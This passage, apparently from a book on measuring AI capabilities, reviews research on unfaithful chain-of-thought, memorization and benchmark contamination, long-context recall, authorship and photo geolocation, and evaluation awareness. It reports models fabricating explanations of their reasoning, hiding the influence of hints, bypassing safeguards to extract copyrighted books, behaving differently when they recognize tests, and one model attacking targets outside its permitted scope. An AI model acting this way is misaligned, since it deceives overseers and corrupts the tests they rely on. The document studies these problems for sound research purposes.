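The rules that people and models state, and the patterns in their errors, are indirect evidence of the methods they use. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic examined the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. They identified features that respond to recognizable things, such as a number ending in 6, and traced how these features affected one another and the answer.

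The model used two paths at once. One roughly estimated the sum. The other worked out only the last digit, using something like a memorized table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Neither path could produce the answer alone, but combining them could. For example, if the first path narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, the only possibility ending in 5 is 95.

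When the researchers asked Claude how it had done the sum, it described the method that children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the one, then add the tens. This method gives the correct answer, 95, but Claude had not used it. Its training had taught it to add and, separately, to explain addition the way people do. An answer that matches a model's stated rule therefore does not prove that the model used the rule. This limits the evidence from Beger and colleagues, who found that models' grids agreed with their stated rules in more than 90% of cases and took this as support for treating the rules as the models' reasoning.

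Millière and Rathkopf imagined a model that adds by a general procedure different from ours, and Claude comes close to being such a model. Its method is unfamiliar but not a shortcut, since each entry in its table of last digits works for any two numbers with those endings. The same features were also active when the model had to work out the year a journal volume appeared.

Anthropic's researchers also found that a model's written reasoning sometimes misrepresented its calculation. When asked for the square root of 0.64, the model did take the square root of 64, as it had written. But when it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it could not compute, it claimed to have used a calculator that it did not have and apparently guessed. When someone suggested an answer to a similar problem, it chose intermediate steps that would lead to that answer.

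These traces cover individual prompts in a model that is now old, and they are incomplete. In a related experiment on how the model recognizes unfamiliar names, the researchers often had to change features by unnaturally large amounts to affect its behavior, which suggests they had found only part of the mechanism.

### Hints that change the answer

Tracing a computation in this way is slow. A simpler test is to plant a hint in the question, check whether it changes the answer, and look for any mention of it in the model's chain of thought. Chen and colleagues did this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Their hints included a user's opinion and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%.

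Comparing a model's answers with and without a hint lets an experimenter check whether its explanation omits the hint's influence. If the model answers B without a hint and C with a hint pointing to C, an explanation that derives C purely from the subject matter is incomplete. A few of these changes will be coincidences, because models' answers vary a little from run to run.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) applied the same idea to 12 open-weight reasoning models, which write out their thinking before a separate final answer. It examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced the result. In 55.4% of them, the model acknowledged the hint in its thinking but not in its answer. In 0.5%, it acknowledged the hint only in its answer, and in 11.8% it mentioned the hint in neither place. A reader who saw only the final answers would learn about the hint in about 33% of cases,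 and one who also read the thinking would learn about it in about 88%.

These models acknowledged hints in their thinking more often than the two in Chen and colleagues' study, but the studies used different models and hints, so this is not clear evidence of progress. The averages also hide large differences. For some combinations of model and hint, more than 90% of the influenced cases had an acknowledgment in the thinking and none in the answer. Acknowledgment is also a fairly lenient standard, because a model can mention a hint without disclosing that the hint decided its answer. Even so, the results strongly support giving overseers access to the thinking, since it contained most of the evidence.

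### Answers with no written reasoning

A chain of thought can help an overseer only if the model needs to write one. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, measured how much models can do without one by making them answer mathematics problems immediately. In December 2025, Greenblatt reported that Claude Opus 4.5 could solve about half of the problems that would take a typical entrant in a high-school mathematics competition 3.5 minutes. The length of problem that models could solve at this rate had been doubling roughly every nine months. Greenblatt did not time any people, but used Opus 4.5's estimates of how long they would need.

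In January 2026 Greenblatt reported on questions that combine several facts, such as which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. The model has to recall that Tesla died at 86 and that element 86 is radon, but answer only "radon". Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of such two-step questions correctly without writing anything first, and 34% of three-step questions. GPT-4, from 2023, answered about 10% of the two-step questions correctly. Many people could also answer a two-step question in their heads, and could then be asked how they did it. A model can be asked too, but the addition example suggests that its explanation may be invented afterwards.

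Greenblatt also found that irrelevant text in the prompt can improve a model's accuracy. Opus 4.5 got 45% of competition problems right when it had to answer immediately, and 51% when the prompt included a meaningless sequence of numbers before the answer, such as counting upward from 1. The extra text gave the model more positions at which to compute. Counting would be unlikely to help if the model were only recalling answers from its training data, so the improvement is some evidence that it was working them out.

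## Memorized answers and recall over long texts

If a question appeared in a model's training data, the model may be able to recall the answer without working it out. Language models remember much of their training text because developers first train them to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. Training adjusts the model to make the correct token more likely. After trillions of tokens, the model has learned grammar, facts and styles, and can recite some passages exactly.

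### People and models at predicting the next word

People are surprisingly bad at predicting the next token. For *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) built a website where 60 people guessed each token of random web passages in turn, seeing the right one after every guess. Over 18,530 guesses, people were right 29% of the time and GPT-3 56%. GPT-Neo-125M, which is more than a thousand times smaller than GPT-3, beat every player. Practice made little difference. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and their accuracy was between 26% and 32%.

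Some of the gap may have come from the format, since players weren't used to how models split words. The gap narrowed considerably when the researchers counted only whole-word tokens, but this also removed many rare names, where a model's wide knowledge helps most.

A single best guess doesn't show how likely the guesser thinks the other options are. In a second experiment, 54 people saw the real next token beside one proposed by a small version of GPT-2, and estimated how likely each was to be the real one. They again did worse than the model, though the researchers suspect this was partly because people are bad at putting numbers on their confidence.

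Memorized passages probably do not explain these results. In a separate check, GPT-Neo-1.3B was right 54.5% of the time on text from its training set and 54.7% of the time on held-out text. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) notes that models may predict better than people because they store more general knowledge, and may still plan poorly. GPT-2 was superhuman at prediction but wrote less coherently than people do, because a writer needs only one good continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones.

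### Testing whether a model has memorized a text

To find out whether a model has memorized a book, researchers can give it a passage and see whether it continues word for word. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, gave models 50 tokens and calculated the probability that they would produce exactly the next 50:

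*p* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₅₀

Each factor is the probability that the model assigns to the correct token, given everything before it. If every factor were 0.56, *p* would be about one in four trillion, and if every factor were 0.9, *p* would be about 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as memorized if *p* was at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 87% per token. They repeated the test every ten characters through each book. In books published after the models were trained, only copyright notices and popular quotations met this threshold.

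In tests of 14 models on 200 books, most of the models had not memorized most of the books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from a large collection of books, but about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. A low average rate is therefore weak evidence of whether a model has memorized a particular text, such as a popular test. Given just "Mr. and Mrs. D", the model generated a near-exact copy of the whole novel. People have learned whole scriptures by heart, but only through years of deliberate study.

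Commercial models can do this too. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, gave four of them the opening of the same novel and repeatedly asked them to continue. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 complied and reproduced 76.8% and 70.3% of the novel, counting only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. The other two complied only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then reproduced 95.8%, while GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter. Most attempts on other books recovered 10% or less. These figures are minimums, because a model may refuse to recite text it has memorized.

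Researchers disagree about how long a match must be to count. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) reported recovering up to 85–90% of some books from models they had trained further. Cooper (2026), who worked on both of the earlier extraction studies, rejects that figure in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* because it counts matches of only five words, pooled over 100 attempts at each excerpt. Researchers normally require about 37 words, since shorter matches can easily be coincidences.

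Liu and colleagues' own breakdown supports much of this criticism. When they tested books by authors not in the extra training data, they recovered 48.5% of the average book, but only 5.6% of the matched words, or roughly 3% of a book, were in runs of 50 words or more. Long runs covered much more of a few books, including 69% of *Coraline*.

### Comparing public questions with fresh ones

The same method can reveal that a test was in a model's training data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each question in MATH-500, a public set of mathematics problems, and the model correctly supplied the rest of the text for more than half of them. This is strong evidence of contamination, but it doesn't show how much it raised the model's score.

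To estimate how much contamination raises a model's score, researchers compare its score on public questions with its score on fresh ones. Suppose a model gets 90% of the public questions right and 78% of the fresh ones. The 12-point gap could come from contamination, or the fresh questions could be harder. Scores from people who have seen neither set help separate these explanations.

| People's scores, public and fresh | People's gap | Model's gap | Gap left to explain |
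|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 80% | 0 points | 12 points | 12 points |
| 80% and 74% | 6 points | 12 points | 6 points |
| 80% and 68% | 12 points | 12 points | 0 points |

The whole gap can be due to contamination only in the first row. Even there, the fresh questions might contain something that lowers models' scores but not people's, such as larger numbers.

The gap also understates how much the model has memorized, because it would have answered many of the memorized questions correctly anyway. If it memorized a random share *m* of the public answers and solves 78% of the rest, its public score is *m* + 0.78(1 − *m*). This equals 0.90 when *m* is about 0.55, so the model could have memorized more than half of the public test and gained only 12 points.

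Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison of this kind in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They had people write 1,205 new word problems, called GSM1k, to match the public set GSM8k in number of steps and size of answers. Fourteen people then solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes, averaging 4.07 from the old set and 4.36 from the new one. With so few people, the test could have missed a modest difference in difficulty. But two models released before GSM8k also did about equally well on both sets, which helps rule out a difference that affects only models.

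Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, and the Phi and Mistral models scored lower at almost every size. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8k's questions tended to have larger drops, as one would expect if the models had memorized some of the questions. But much of the models' performance did not come from memorization. Phi-2's score dropped by 6%, but it still solved over half of the new problems.

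The strongest models of the time showed almost no drop. Zhang and colleagues think that these models reasoned well enough not to need remembered answers, and point out that Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop. The strongest models may still have memorized the test, because a model that can solve 95% of the problems unaided would gain at most five percentage points by memorizing every answer.

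Annual contests allow comparison with more people. *MathArena* (2025) compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. It used contestants' results to adjust for difficulty, assuming that contestants at the same percentile are equally good each year. Many models scored 10% to 20% higher on the older contest than this adjustment predicted, and one scored about 40% higher. The leading models' scores on the older contest were inflated, but these models also far outperformed the top 1% of contestants on new problems, which showed real mathematical ability.

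### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks based on bug reports from public Python projects. The model gets the report and the code as it was before the fix, and hidden tests check its repair. It was a standard measure of coding ability until February 2026, when OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives contamination as one of two reasons. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fix or specific wording from some of the tasks. In one case, Gemini did so when given only the task's identification code.

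The other reason is that many of the hidden tests were faulty. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, most often tests that rejected correct solutions. That is 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark, so a programmer with no inside knowledge would struggle to score much above 84%.

Faulty tests also make memory more valuable. One test required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description did not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that a later version of the software had added this parameter. A better programmer who had never seen that version could easily have failed the test.

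OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some tests reject good solutions and others accept incomplete ones, so the errors can lower or raise scores.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, kept the tasks from SWE-bench Verified but disguised the code. They reworded the bug reports, renamed files and functions ("QuerySet" might become "LedgerSuite"), reordered definitions and rewrote the code near the bug without changing what it did. These changes lowered the success rates of four models, including small versions of recent ones, by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points.

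Odd names could confuse any programmer, so the drop alone does not prove that the models had relied on memory. But Chen and colleagues also disguised tasks created after the models' release. The models solved about as many of these tasks with the disguise as without it, although they needed more steps. This is good evidence that the disguise had removed familiar material from the older tasks, not just made them harder.

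### Recall within a long prompt

A model can also recall text from its prompt, much as a person consults an open book. A well-known demonstration used Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with almost no presence on the web. *Cartridges* (2025) describes the test materials as a grammar book, a word list and 375 sentences with translations. In 2024, Google reported that Gemini 1.5, with such materials in its prompt, translated English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had learned from the same content.

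The model may not have learned in the way a person would. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024) tested Gemini with different parts of the grammar book in its prompt. In one sentence the study examines, the book's translated examples did more than its explanations to help the model get the grammar right. In another, the model translated the name "Camat" as "District Officer", its meaning in Indonesian, apparently relying on its training when it found no translation in the prompt.

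*Understanding In-Context Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) found that grammar explanations also did little to improve translation from Manchu, even when the prompt contained only those relevant to the sentence. Someone who assumed the model had learned from the grammar would therefore overestimate how well it translates a language with a good grammar book but few translated sentences.

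Models are now extremely good at finding a single fact in a long text. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), a Gemini 3 model answered every such question correctly and cited the right evidence, even when the text was a million characters long. That is more than three times the length of *The Great Gatsby* and would take a person about 12 hours to read at 250 words a minute. The questions also required a little inference, such as working out that a vegan would avoid fish. Few people could remember every detail after one reading, so this is very probably a superhuman component ability, although the comparison is based on ordinary human limits, not a measured human score.

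Finding facts gets harder when the text contains several similar items. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) collects results from MRCR v2, a test in which a model must retrieve a particular one of eight similar items hidden in a text. Near a million tokens, or roughly four million characters, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76%, GPT-5.4 36.6% and Gemini 3 Pro 24.5%. All three models can accept a prompt of that length, so the length a model accepts is a poor guide to how reliably it can use the text.

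Models do much worse when they have to combine many facts. Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA* tests whether they can combine information from long, fragmented medical records, as people do when they review insurance claims. The highest pass rates were 43.9% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 41.7% for GPT-6 Astra, which are among the strongest models available in late 2026.

Earlier tests found the same weakness. *Oolong* (2025) reported that leading models did poorly when they had to combine information from across a long text. In *CorpusQA* (2026), which asks questions about whole collections of documents, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 80 with 128,000 tokens to 51 with a million. Task complexity matters as well as length. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) found that GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 could do well on long texts, but their scores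 dropped sharply as the tasks became more complex.

A model that reasons well can still score low on such a test because it misses facts. If it finds each fact 98% of the time and a question requires 30 facts, it will find all of them only about 55% of the time, and even perfect reasoning cannot make up for the missing ones. People might do no better from a single reading; a claims reviewer would instead take notes, go back to the documents and check the totals. But an overseer who saw a model find any sentence in a thousand pages might wrongly expect it to summarize them just as reliably.

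### Does recall deserve credit?

One view is that recall spoils the measurement, because a test samples a much larger set of problems and a model that remembers the sample may do worse on the rest. OpenAI compares contamination to showing students the exam in advance. They may not memorize the answers, but they will do better than students who haven't seen the exam.

The other view is that knowledge is part of competence. We don't fault a doctor for remembering a similar case, and a programmer who knows a project well is more useful to its maintainers. Chen and colleagues' results give this view some support. When they disguised the code, the models spent over 80% of their additional steps exploring it, so part of what the models had lost was knowledge of how the project was organized. Unlike a memorized fix for an old bug, which helps only with the test, that knowledge would also help with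 the project's next bug.

On the first view, an overseer who wants to know how well a model reasons would ignore the 90% in the earlier example and start from the 78%. Even 78% may overstate the model's reasoning, because a model trained on millions of word problems can match many new ones to a familiar pattern. A student can do this too, but has far fewer problems to draw on.

An overseer who takes the second view can still use the 90%, but only for work as familiar to the model as the public questions. If a share *s* of the work is that familiar and the rest is like the fresh questions, the expected score is 78 + 12*s* percent. The share may be close to 1 for popular open-source software and close to 0 for a company's private code. For the private code, 78% is the better estimate, provided the code is no less familiar to the model than the fresh questions were.

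## Identifying authors, places and tests from faint cues

A model that has read much of the web can connect a small detail in a text or photograph with something it learned in training. It may recognize a writer from a habit of phrasing, or a country from its road markings. The text or photograph can be new to the model, so checks for memorized test questions would not reveal this ability. An overseer who judges by what a person would notice is likely to underestimate it.

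### Personal details in ordinary posts

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, tested whether models could infer eight personal attributes, including age, income and location, from comments in 520 people's Reddit profiles. In one illustration, a commuter complains about waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 infers that the writer lives in Melbourne, which is known for this maneuver.

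GPT-4, the best of nine models, matched the researchers' own labels for the profiles 85.5% of the time. The researchers kept only the labels they felt quite certain about. They could see which forum each comment came from and could search the web in the hardest cases, while the models saw only the comments. The score doesn't show that GPT-4 beat people, because if it was right about something the researchers had got wrong, its answer was marked wrong, as in Manheim's example of a model that finds cancers radiologists miss.

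GPT-4 still seems to have done things the researchers could not. They needed the forum's name to infer 51 of the details, and GPT-4 worked out many of these from the text alone. Its clearest advantage was speed. The labelling took about 112 hours, and Staab and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 was 240 times faster, which would be about half an hour. Removing the obvious clues only partly prevented these inferences. After a commercial tool deleted the place names it detected, GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to 55%.

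### Naming the author of an unsigned text

By November 2026, models could often name a text's author. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave models a single text and asked who wrote it. The models had no web access, list of candidates or other writing samples.

The best-controlled test used 15,136 reviews that 3,342 researchers had written for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. The conference had never published the reviews or the reviewers' identities, so no model could have memorized the answers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer 55% of the time. Guessing at random from the list of reviewers would be right about 0.03% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 49%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the only open-weight model tested, scored 5%.

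Desai and colleagues also tested stories and Reddit comments that appeared online after Fable 5.2's knowledge cutoff. The results depended heavily on how much of a person's writing the model had probably seen in training. For the ICML reviewers, the researchers asked the model to rate how well it knew each name, from 0 to 3.

| Texts | Fable 5.2, correct author |
|---|---|
| ICML reviews, reviewer rated 0 | 0% |
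| ICML reviews, reviewer rated 3 | 76% |
| Reddit comments, user not active in that forum in the past year | 2% |
| Reddit comments, user with over 500 posts there in the past year | 69% |
| Stories, author with no profile on the book site Goodreads | 4% |
| Stories, author with over 10,000 Goodreads ratings | 100% |

Some cues are easy to see, such as reviewers citing their own work. Of 1,559 published journal reviews, 106 did this, and Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 80% of them, compared with 17% of the rest. The topic is another strong clue. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only the title and abstract of 34 new papers and asked it to name two researchers who work on the problem. It named one of the paper's authors 53% of the time. When it was given the full text and asked who wrote it, it was right 76% of the time. The extra text probably explains much of the difference, but the change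 of question may also have helped.

Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer of a paper on wellbeing. Its explanation cited the reviewer's description of their own field, a specialist argument about economic growth, and British spelling. This is a single demonstration, and the explanation may not match the model's actual method, just as Claude's account of how it adds numbers did not. If the explanation is right, another expert could have noticed the same clues. But people don't know the interests and habits of thousands of possible authors, much as radiologists have no tally of which X-ray views go with which patients.

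Identifying reviewers from their reviews is very probably a superhuman component ability. A researcher may recognize a close colleague's reviews, but probably no one could name half the reviewers of a large conference without a list. The study does not compare models with people, so the size of the models' advantage is unknown.

An overseer who asks the model how sure it is could underestimate it further. On the recently published texts, Fable 5.2's average confidence was 17%, but it was right 27% of the time. When its confidence was at least 25%, it was right 87% of the time. A quick test at low reasoning effort could also lead an overseer to underestimate the model. On a small number of Reddit accounts that it rated as slightly familiar, Fable 5.2's accuracy rose from 8% at low effort to 38% at maximum effort.

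Models can also recognize each other's writing. Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but for only 20% of texts by models from eight other developers.

### Locating photographs

Whether models are better than people at locating photographs depends on who the models are compared with. In the online game GeoGuessr, players look around a Google Street View scene and guess its location on a map. In early 2025, *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models* reported that OpenAI's o1 named the right country for 84.5% of images and the right city for 14.2%. The paper's human baseline came from eight volunteers with little or no experience of the game, including the researchers.

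*GeoAgent* (2026) compared models with six beginner and intermediate players over 380 rounds and concluded that leading models do better than non-experts. That is probably right, but the players' average errors ranged from 1,720 to 3,751 km, so six different players might have produced a very different human baseline.

Experts are much harder to beat. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoGuesser Bench*, tested 23 models on 42 rounds from the finals of the game's world championships. They calculated the score for a guess that is *d* kilometres from the right place as

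*S* = 5000 × e^(−*d*/1,492)

Claude Opus 4.8, the best model, averaged 4,352 points, the score for a guess 207 km away. The better of the two finalists' guesses in each round averaged 4,770 points, equivalent to 70 km. The players had only a minute, while the models could take up to 40 steps, but the players had a map and the models had to give coordinates without one. Taking the better of two guesses also raised the human score. The strongest models of late 2026, which Mao and colleagues did not test, may have closed the gap.

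A model can score low in this study despite considerable ability. On 80 other locations, GPT-5.2 averaged 1,243 points, the score for an error of about 2,000 km, because it declined to answer most of the questions and got zero for each of those. On the roughly 23 locations where it did answer, it averaged 4,324 points, slightly more than GPT-5.4 averaged on all 80. GPT-5.2 may have answered only the easier questions, but an overseer who saw just the overall score would think it was bad at identifying locations.

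Skill at this task is also weak evidence of skill at related ones. Opus 4.8 correctly answered only 26% of the questions that required it to move around a scene and find, read or count nearby objects, and no model exceeded 35%.

Models' explanations also do not reliably show how they locate a photograph. *GeoRC* (2026) compared models' reasoning with that of three champion-level players, including the reigning world champion. It found that any gap in accuracy may be small, but that models' explanations often invented details, missed fine ones, or rationalized an answer the model had already chosen.

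### Recognizing a test

Tests also contain faint cues, such as unusually tidy instructions or a lack of consequences for wrong answers. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell from such cues that someone is testing it. Early evidence came from a single demonstration in 2024, when Claude 3 Opus noticed an out-of-place sentence in a long text and speculated that someone had inserted it as a joke or a test.

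In *Large language models often know when they are being evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models can tell tests from real use. They gave nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked which came from tests and which from real use, as Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues describe in *EvalDetectBench* (2026). The best AUC was 0.83, where guessing would give 0.5. For transcripts of a model acting as an agent, using tools to carry out a task, the best AUC was 0.95.

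Li and colleagues updated the method with 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. They asked each model up to five yes-or-no questions about each transcript, such as whether it came from a benchmark or from normal use. The transcript's score is the share of answers that point to a test. They chose the questions separately for each model, because a set that works well for one model can understate another's ability. The 12 models' AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. In each of the three companies' model families, the newest model did best.

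Part of such a score can come from recognizing which model wrote a transcript. When Li and colleagues had six models judge real conversations involving each of the six, all of them rated those involving Claude Opus 4.5 as the least test-like. If a researcher took the real transcripts mostly from Claude and the tests mostly from other models, a judge could separate them by style alone, like the fake-news detector that learned to recognize Reuters. Li and colleagues therefore adjusted some of their results for this effect, but not the range of 0.76 to 0.89.

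It is not clear whether models are now better than people at recognizing tests. Li and colleagues compared models only with one another. Comparing their figures with a human score from a different collection of transcripts would be unfair, because AUC depends on how obvious the tests are and how ordinary the real conversations look. A fair comparison would give people and current models the same transcripts. The evidence does support the claim that models are well above chance and improving.

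*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal states of six models. For every model, the classifiers separated test prompts from real ones with an AUC above 0.7. As with race in X-rays, this shows that the models' internal states contain this information, but not that the models use it.

### What developers reported in 2026

Developers usually report how often a model mentions in its written reasoning that it may be in a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception. It also covers a simulation in which OpenAI replayed its staff's real coding tasks with a new model and simulated tools.

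Anthropic measured Claude Mythos Preview differently, using the model's internal activity. The figure in the table comes from *Evaluation Awareness*, a digest of developers' findings. The figure for Claude Opus 4.7 comes from *The Evaluation Differential* (2026).

| Model | Setting | Sign of awareness | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's main behavioral tests | Internal activity | about 29% |
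| Claude Opus 4.7 | One alignment test | Written reasoning | about 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo Research's tests | Written reasoning | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo Research's tests, same reasoning effort | Written reasoning | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Simulated coding work | Written reasoning | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Simulated coding work | Written reasoning | 9.6% |
| Several models | The original coding work | Written reasoning | 0.76% |

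At maximum reasoning effort, Astra's rate in Apollo's tests was 50.6%. The rows are hard to compare across companies because the tests and measures differ. They also show how often a model suspects a test, not how well it can tell tests from real work. A model that suspected a test in every transcript would have a rate of 100% but an AUC of only 0.5. The last row is therefore useful because it shows that models seldom raised the possibility in real work.

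These rates can also be too low, because a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5 was "significant, and not always verbalized". Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 5 verbalized this awareness significantly more often than earlier models.

### Whether recognition changes behavior

A model can recognize a test without changing its behavior. OpenAI calls reasoning about how the model will be graded, rewarded or monitored "metagaming", and acting on that reasoning in a way that undermines the result "oversight gaming". It uses a second model to distinguish the two by reading the first model's written reasoning, but acknowledges that this cannot establish what caused the behavior.

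Experiments that change a model's awareness are better evidence, and their results are mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarizes several:

- Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) strengthened or weakened test awareness and found that safety-related behavior changed, though the size and direction of the effect varied between models.
- Schoen and colleagues (2025) added or removed reasoning about being tested, which changed how often models took covert actions.
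- Knecht and colleagues (2026) made similar changes in open-weight reasoning models and found at most small effects on their answers.

In OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 tasks, a monitor flagged serious misbehavior 34 times for Astra and 73 times for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, a reduction of 53%. Astra mentioned being tested more often, so it might have behaved better because it recognized the test. But when OpenAI counted only tasks where neither model had mentioned a test, the reduction was still about 57%. Test awareness that the models mentioned therefore does not explain the improvement, though they may also have recognized tests without saying so, which could still explain some of it.

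If a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, test results can greatly understate how often it misbehaves in real use. Suppose a model recognizes 900 of 1,000 tests and behaves perfectly in all of them, but misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real. The developer would see 10 failures in 1,000 tests, or 1%. In real use, where the model seldom suspects a test, the rate would be close to 10%.

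Developers have discounted their own results because of this risk. Anthropic decided not to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 from three extreme scenarios, including one about blackmail (quoted in Willison, 2025). The model had often recognized the scenarios as tests, and Anthropic did not trust its behavior to represent what it would do in a real situation. Apollo Research likewise concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence in either direction, given the model's awareness of being tested and the short testing period.

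A model can also behave worse because it thinks nothing is at stake. In simulated cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra sometimes attacked targets outside the permitted scope. It often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly worked out that the targets were fake, its attacks would be much weaker evidence that it would attack real ones. However, the institute had not yet established whether these suspicions affected what Astra did. A mistaken belief about being in a test can matter as much as a correct one. In earlier security incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before exceeding their scope.

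### Judging whether a test looks real

A designer who judges a test realistic by reading it has checked only for cues a person would notice. Asking a model about the test is better, but the result depends on which question the designer asks. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about the motivation behind tasks from two benchmarks of practical work, it almost always answered that the purpose was to get something done. When they asked about the origin of the same transcripts, at least 89% of its answers pointed to a test. A designer who asked only the first question would wrongly conclude that the model could not recognize the tests.

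OpenAI checked its coding simulation by showing GPT-5.6 Sol an original record and a simulated one, and asking which was real. Sol chose Astra's simulated record 42.6% of the time. The rate would have been 50% if the two were indistinguishable, so the simulation was convincing but not perfect. Astra, the model in the simulation, is newer than Sol and might notice differences that Sol missed.

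## How well people predict and judge models

Anyone who gives a model a task is predicting that it can do the task. Nobody can try every question first, so people ask a few and guess from the answers how the model will do on the rest. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) formally defined this way of guessing as the human generalization function and set out to measure it.

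In their notation, *b*(*x* | *f*) is a person's belief, between 0 and 1, that model *f* will answer question *x* correctly. When the person sees the model's answer to another question, *x*′, the belief becomes *b*(*x* | *x*′, *f*). The human generalization function is whatever rule produces this new belief. For example, after someone sees a model solve a physics problem, their belief that it will answer an arithmetic question correctly might rise from 0.80 to 0.95.

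### When the better model does worse

A benchmark gives every model the same questions, so a model that correctly answers every question another model does can't score lower. In practice, people choose the questions based on what they believe about the model. Vafa and colleagues write *h*(*x* | *f*) for the share of use that goes to question *x*, and *t*(*x*) for the result, which is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model's accuracy in use is the sum of *h*(*x* | *f*) × *t*(*x*) over all questions.

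In their example, two models can do all arithmetic. Model A can do nothing else, while Model B can also do multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. After a few questions, the user correctly decides that A is good only for arithmetic. The user also sees B do multivariable calculus and wrongly decides that it can do any mathematics, which would be a safe conclusion about a person. The table assumes that the user has 100 questions of each kind.

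| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Can do | Arithmetic | Arithmetic, multivariable calculus |
| User gives it | Arithmetic | Arithmetic and both kinds of calculus |
| Right answers | 100 of 100 | 200 of 300 |
| Accuracy in use | 100% | 67% |

B is less accurate than A in use, although it is at least as good on every question and gives 100 more right answers. If a wrong answer does *c* times as much harm as a right answer does good, B is worth 200 − 100*c* and A is worth 100, so B is the worse choice only when *c* is greater than 1.

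Vafa and colleagues prove that if one model is at least as good as another on every question, and neither gets everything right or everything wrong, some pattern of use would reverse their ranking. Whether real users reverse it depends on how they generalize.

### Measuring how people generalize

Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgments in an online survey, using questions from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw a model's answer to a different question and could revise the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, nobody revised their estimate, so the researchers concentrated on pairs likely to prompt a revision.

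BERT, a small language model trained on the survey data, predicted with an AUC of 0.81 which pairs would change people's beliefs. According to its predictions, people revise their beliefs more often after a wrong answer than after a right one.

Vafa and colleagues then used BERT as a stand-in for people and compared its predicted beliefs with the results of eight models. They scored the match from 0 to 1 for users with different tolerances for mistakes. A user with a 50% threshold relies on a model if it is more likely to be right than wrong. A user with a 99% threshold lets one wrong answer outweigh 99 right ones.

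| | Score at 50% threshold | Score at 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 (best of eight) | 0.379 (worst of eight) |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.381 |
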